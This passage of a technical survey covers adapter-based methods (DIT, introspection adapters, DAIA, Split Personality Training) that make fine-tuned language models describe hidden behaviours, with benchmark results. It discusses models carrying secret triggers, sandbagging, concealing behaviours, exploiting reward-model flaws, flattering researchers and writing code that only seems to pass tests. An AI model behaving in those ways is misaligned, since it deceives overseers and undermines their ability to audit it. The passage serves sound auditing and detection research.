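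(2, 1) + 1 · (0, 1) = (2, 2)

Without the adapter, the output is (2, 1) again, because W never changed. The update has rank one, so it can only add a multiple of B to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Detaching the adapter recovers the target exactly, so the behavioural match is 100%, but the explanation came from the layer that outputs (2, 2).

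Suppose an adapter adds to both weights of the two-weight network while it is attached. After the training described earlier, w is 1.19, v is 0.84 and the report is 1, which is correct for the detached network. If someone later fine-tunes the underlying w from 1 to 1.2, the correct report becomes 1.2. But with the adapter attached, w is 1.39 and the report is only 1.17. An adapter that changed only v would have brought v to 1, and the report after fine-tuning would be exactly 1.2. So the accuracy of an explanation can depend on which parts of the computation the adapter changes, even though detaching it restores all of them.

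### Describing what fine-tuning changed

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). DIT makes a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from its base model, which is useful when the fine-tuning data is secret or too large to read.

They begin with the answer. They pick a topic, such as Harry Potter, have another model write replies in the style of a fan, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on those replies. Repeating this gives thousands of copies Mᵢ, each with a known description yᵢ. They then freeze all the copies and train one adapter A on them together:

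loss = −average of log p(yᵢ | q), computed by Mᵢ with A attached

Every copy gets the same adapter and the same question q, "What topic were you trained on?", so memorising one answer would not get the loss very low. The adapter has to make the reply depend on each copy's own weights.

In the main test, each copy mentioned its topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, and a judge scored the reported topics from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when they asked the same question without it. A model that guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data.

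The method generalised poorly to other kinds of fine-tuning. A second adapter learned to give the headline behind a set of news stories and scored 4.22, but each adapter scored about 1.2 on the other's task. Adapters trained to report the secret codes for five models also failed, getting none right in 100 tests of each. Goel and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a code without being able to produce it, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy.

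They also point out that the adapter could interfere with the changes it is interpreting. The explainer also has no access to the base model for comparison, because the fine-tuned weights have replaced it.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues train on a much wider range of behaviour, and their main experiments use a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They built almost 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models with harmful roles, models with secret triggers and models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. The first stage of training uses essentially the same loss as DIT, with many differently worded questions x for each model:

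loss = −average of log p(y | x), computed by M + Δᵢ + A

M is the base model, Δᵢ is the frozen change that gave the i-th model its behaviour, and A is the *introspection adapter*, the only part that training updates.

The second stage aims to reduce invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues hold back a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, collect the adapter's reports on those models and have a judge rate them from 1 to 10. They pair a report rated at least 7 with one rated at least two points lower. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss for a better report y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ is:

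loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/r(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/r(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability with the current adapter, r is the probability with the adapter after the first stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better report becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

The main test is AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. An AI agent questions each model with the help of an auditing tool and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With the best tool that reads a model's internals, a group that includes activation oracles, it succeeded 44% of the time. The agent could also chat with the model normally, so the 59% doesn't measure how accurate the adapter's reports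 are. On its own, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

A harder case was a model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. Its explanations never mentioned the aim behind the habits, which was to get a high score. Every training label described a single behaviour, so the adapter was never trained to find what many behaviours have in common.

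Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report behaviour that was already in the base model. They used two AuditBench models as base models and trained new adapters on further fine-tunes of them. One model gave overly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other wrote programs that only appeared to pass their tests. When the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, the adapter reported it in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviour was already in the base model, the rates were 8% and 10%.

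The drop makes sense because every model in the second case had the behaviour and no label mentioned it, so the training rewarded the adapter for leaving it out. Shenoy and colleagues find it surprising that the adapter reported it at all. They compare these rates with the models' 0% rate without an adapter. A stricter comparison would be how often the same adapter names these behaviours in models that don't have them.

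### Invented reports

That comparison matters because introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues say these behaviours usually come from the adapter's training set, and that the problem is especially bad on the base model, which never had the implanted behaviours.

Their sandbagging test gives some idea of how reliable a report is. On two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, the adapter claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses. On AuditBench models that don't sandbag, it did so in 15.8%. If an auditor thinks that one model in ten sandbags, a single claim should raise the probability for that model from 10% to about 19%. The details were also mostly wrong. A typical claim was that the model would answer current-events questions incorrectly without a password, which copies the format of the training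 examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested the released adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five replies described the right behaviour.

The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into its replies and 0% for one that switches to French entirely. It was also 100% for a model that formats its answers as a computer terminal session, but near zero for one that rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for help. The two perfect scores may not fairly measure generalisation. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of the training data and found both models' datasets in the part used to train the adapter, though they couldn't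 confirm that the released version used this split.

On the two models where the adapter failed completely, at least 99% of its replies confidently described the wrong behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of replies were made up. The model with no hidden behaviour should have answered that it gives thorough replies. It gave that answer on 55% of questions without the adapter and 36% with it.

When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the LoRA settings used to implant the French phrases, the hit rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. These results are for a 14-billion-parameter model. Shenoy and colleagues found that larger models report more accurately, so the 70B adapter may be more reliable.

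Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. They average the model's activations on this data and subtract its average on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction for the learned behaviour. The loss has three parts:

loss = L_text + λ_A · L_align + λ_S · L_describe

The first part trains the model to continue general statements about itself. The second keeps its activations close to the behaviour's direction as it does so, and the third discourages it from performing the behaviour instead of describing it. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and 29% of replies were inventions. Independent raters who checked a sample of the judgements still found that the introspection adapter invented more, but by a factor of 1.3–1.7 instead of two.

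The fine-tuned weights have to stay frozen during this training. When Kutsyk and Zieliński let them change too, the correct reports largely disappeared. This may be because training could then reduce the loss by altering the representation of the behaviour instead of connecting it to the report.

### Existing knowledge or the adapter's own

If the adapter can invent a behaviour, an accurate report might also come partly from the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter mostly brings out information already in the model, and their best evidence is that even a very small adapter helps. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A rank-one adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full adapter, which has rank 16 and covers every layer.

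The fixed vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain a different correct answer for each of them. If two models give different correct reports, the difference has to come from their own weights.

Shenoy and colleagues also used the *logit lens* on one model that adds safety warnings to every sentence. This method converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into likely words. Words related to safety equipment appeared in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before the output. With the adapter attached, they lasted to the final layer.

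Even a 2.38-fold increase can still leave the rate low, though, because models report so little without help. In a related test of Qwen3 models, the rate without an adapter was below 10%, and 2.38 times that would be less than 25%. A fixed vector could also just make a model more willing to claim that it has a quirk, which would produce both more correct reports and more false ones.

The choice of models used to train the adapter affects its reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles in the training set, the adapter's rate of correct reports on a group of misaligned AuditBench models averaged 25.6%, compared with 40.5% on the same group when they left those models out. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, but Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

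Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their method by saving a model at five points while it learned to switch to French after a secret trigger. They trained an adapter for each version on the same data. The hit rate was at most 8% for the two versions that had barely learned the behaviour and over 50% for the three that had learned it. An adapter that only repeated the training data should have succeeded with all five.

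The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuned model supplies a signal and the adapter supplies a set of expected answers. The report is usually right when the signal is strong, but when it is weak, the adapter defaults to the answers that were most common in its training data. An auditor can't tell these cases apart by how fluent the report is.

### Side effects that nobody implanted

In all of these tests, someone had chosen the behaviour in advance. Developers may be more worried about side effects, such as a customer-service model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) took 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compared each with its base model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories.

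A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. If a category's average score rose by between 0.08 and 0.60 from the base model to the fine-tuned one, for example from 1.5 to 1.9, the correct report was "slightly riskier". These labels describe the fine-tuned model as measured without an introspection adapter attached.

Yoshida and colleagues also designed a new adapter. In a standard introspection adapter, a layer's output is the sum of the base output, the fine-tuning update and the adapter's own contribution:

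output = W₀x + Δh + BAx

Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) takes the base output and the update Δh as separate inputs:

output = W₀x + B · [A₁ · norm(W₀x) ; A₂ · norm(Δh)]

The semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one, and "norm" puts each on a standard scale. The table gives the average of several accuracy and F1 scores, in percent. The probe takes the fine-tuned model's activations as input, and the last column shows the score from always guessing the most common label.

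| | Standard adapter | DAIA | Probe | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 51.9 | 52.1 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 49.4 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 30.4 |
| New models, new categories | 35.3 | 41.3 | 36.8 | 33.7 |

The adapters can detect some unplanned changes, but not reliably. In the hardest setting, DAIA identified the direction of Gemma's changes 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always guessing the most common direction. The probe did about as well as the adapters overall, so there is little reason to prefer an adapter for a simple verdict. An adapter can also describe the change in prose, and DAIA's descriptions scored higher than the standard adapter's in every setting.

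DAIA has an advantage over the standard adapter, but it changes the model more. The standard adapter leaves Δh in the sum, so the layer still computes what the fine-tuned model would, plus an extra term. DAIA replaces Δh with a learned transformation of it. While DAIA is attached, the network answering the question is therefore effectively a new model that receives the fine-tuning update as an input, rather than the fine-tuned model itself. When Yoshida and colleagues added Δh back, one of the scores for Qwen fell from 32.5 to 26.6, though this result varied a lot between runs.

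They also used patching to find which parts of the model produce the verdict. They ran pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier than the base model, on the same question and copied activations between them. The largest effects came from the outputs of the base weights in late layers, not from the adapter's outputs. This suggests that the original weights contribute much of the computation behind the verdict. But the adapter in earlier layers has already affected the inputs to those late layers, so the result doesn't show that the adapter contributed little.

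### Ordinary answers while the adapter is attached

Detaching the adapter protects users from any changes it makes to the model's behavior, but the explanation may still describe the model with the adapter attached rather than the one they use. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's responses to the same ordinary prompts with the adapter on and off. Shenoy and colleagues don't report this comparison.

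A model's answers very probably differ when the adapter is attached. LoRA changed Qwen's answers to hint questions even with a KL penalty, and the Gemma model that learned to detect added vectors did much worse at arithmetic with its adapter attached. Kutsyk and Zieliński saw a more direct effect. In rare cases, their adapter made a model perform its hidden behaviour, such as giving a recipe, when asked to describe it.

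The labels should help, because they describe each model as it behaves without the adapter. But introspective coupling could still make the explanations fit the attached model. Guo and colleagues saw coupling with LoRA only at rank 96 and above, so a rank-16 adapter may be less prone to it, although the tasks are too different to be sure. Researchers could check by calculating Self and Orig scores, treating the attached model as the current one and the detached model as the original.

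### Training only the inserted vector

One way to avoid the problem is to leave every weight of the model alone, even during the explanation. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), whose work the company AE Studio presents, do this in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They build on SelfIE, the untrained method described earlier, with an adapter that changes only the inserted vector h:

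f(h) = α · h + b

The number α sets the vector's strength, and b is a vector added to every input, the same one each time. Together, α and b contain 4,097 trainable numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Pepper and colleagues trained this adapter and several larger ones on descriptions of SAE features. A lower loss on held-out features is better.

| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
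| α only | 1 | 4.54 |
| α and b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Low-rank matrix | 528,000 | 1.65 |
| Full matrix and b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the improvement to b. They also find that the simplest adapters transfer best to other datasets, because an adapter that treats every direction alike can't memorise special cases.

To see what b contributes, they retrained the adapter on labels written in all capitals. They conclude that b mostly carries the format and style of the descriptions, while the inserted activation supplies the subject. Much of the fall in loss may therefore come from learning how labels are worded. The fixed vector in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment could play a similar role.

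However, training makes the model's descriptions identify the subject more often. On Wikipedia topics absent from the training data, a search engine given the model's description ranked the correct topic first 94% of the time, up from about 1% without training. Both figures use the best of six strengths for the inserted vector.

The method can also recover an intermediate step that the model never writes down. When asked in which country the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born, the model answers only "Chile". Pepper and colleagues collected descriptions of its activations at many layers and positions and looked for "Pablo Neruda". Across 500 questions of this kind, at least one description contained the missing name for 91%, compared with 56% without training. Only about 4% of the individual descriptions contained it.

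If the inserted vector is too strong or too weak, the description can be fluent but unrelated to the vector. Before training, the model described one feature for event-handling code as "a small hill or mound of earth". Training makes such errors less common but doesn't eliminate them.

Training the adapter leaves the target's own weights unchanged, so the explanation is about the original model. However, this method covers a narrower range of questions, because the adapter learns to put a vector into words but not to predict how the target's answer would change without a hint.

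### Switching the adapter on only for the report

Another design keeps LoRA but applies it only to the words of the explanation. At each token, an attention layer computes a *key* and a *value*, which later tokens use to retrieve information from that token. If the adapter is off until the question about the model's behaviour, the keys and values for everything before the question are exactly those of the original model.

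*Activated LoRA* (2025) introduced such an adapter to save computing time. An ordinary adapter must reprocess the whole conversation before writing its first word, but this one reuses the keys and values the base model has already stored. With 10,000 tokens of conversation and 100 new ones, the attention calculation for the first word takes roughly a hundredth as much work as with an ordinary adapter. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds the method to the widely used vLLM software and reports that the base model can also reuse what the adapter stored for the earlier text.

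*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested how this restriction affects explanations. The adapter gives the model a second, honest personality that reviews the model's reply and ends with a pass or fail verdict. The software removes the review before the conversation continues, so it can't influence later answers. The adapter is off while the model writes its reply. In the simpler version, it is on while the model rereads the conversation and writes the review. In the masked version, it is on only for the review itself.

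They tried both on a Llama-3.3-70B model that exploits invented flaws in a reward model and has learned never to admit it. Half of the test replies exploited a flaw.

| Reviewer | Bad replies caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
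| Adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

In both adapter rows, the training examples came from the ordinary Llama and never mentioned the invented flaws. The reviews still often mentioned specific flaws, such as a supposed preference for replies that include a country's population. That information could only have come from the altered model's own weights, so this is some of the clearest evidence that an adapter can bring out knowledge the model already has.

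Keeping the earlier activations intact lowered accuracy by about 11 points, or about nine when the training examples came from the altered model itself. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. They suggest that the unmasked adapter may learn to strengthen signs of misbehaviour while it reads the reply, making them easier to find during the review.

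If so, the more accurate reviewer examines new activations, which the adapter has altered to make the review easier, rather than the ones that produced the reply. This may be acceptable for catching bad replies, where only the verdict matters, but an explanation of how the model reached its reply should probably come from the masked version.

Even in the masked version, it's unclear which model a prediction describes. To explain how its answer would change without a hint, the model may have to work out the new answer while writing the explanation, with the adapter on. The earlier activations would come from the original model, but the predicted answer could still be the one the model would give with the adapter on. To check, a researcher would have to detach the adapter and ask the question without the hint, even though the explanation was supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.
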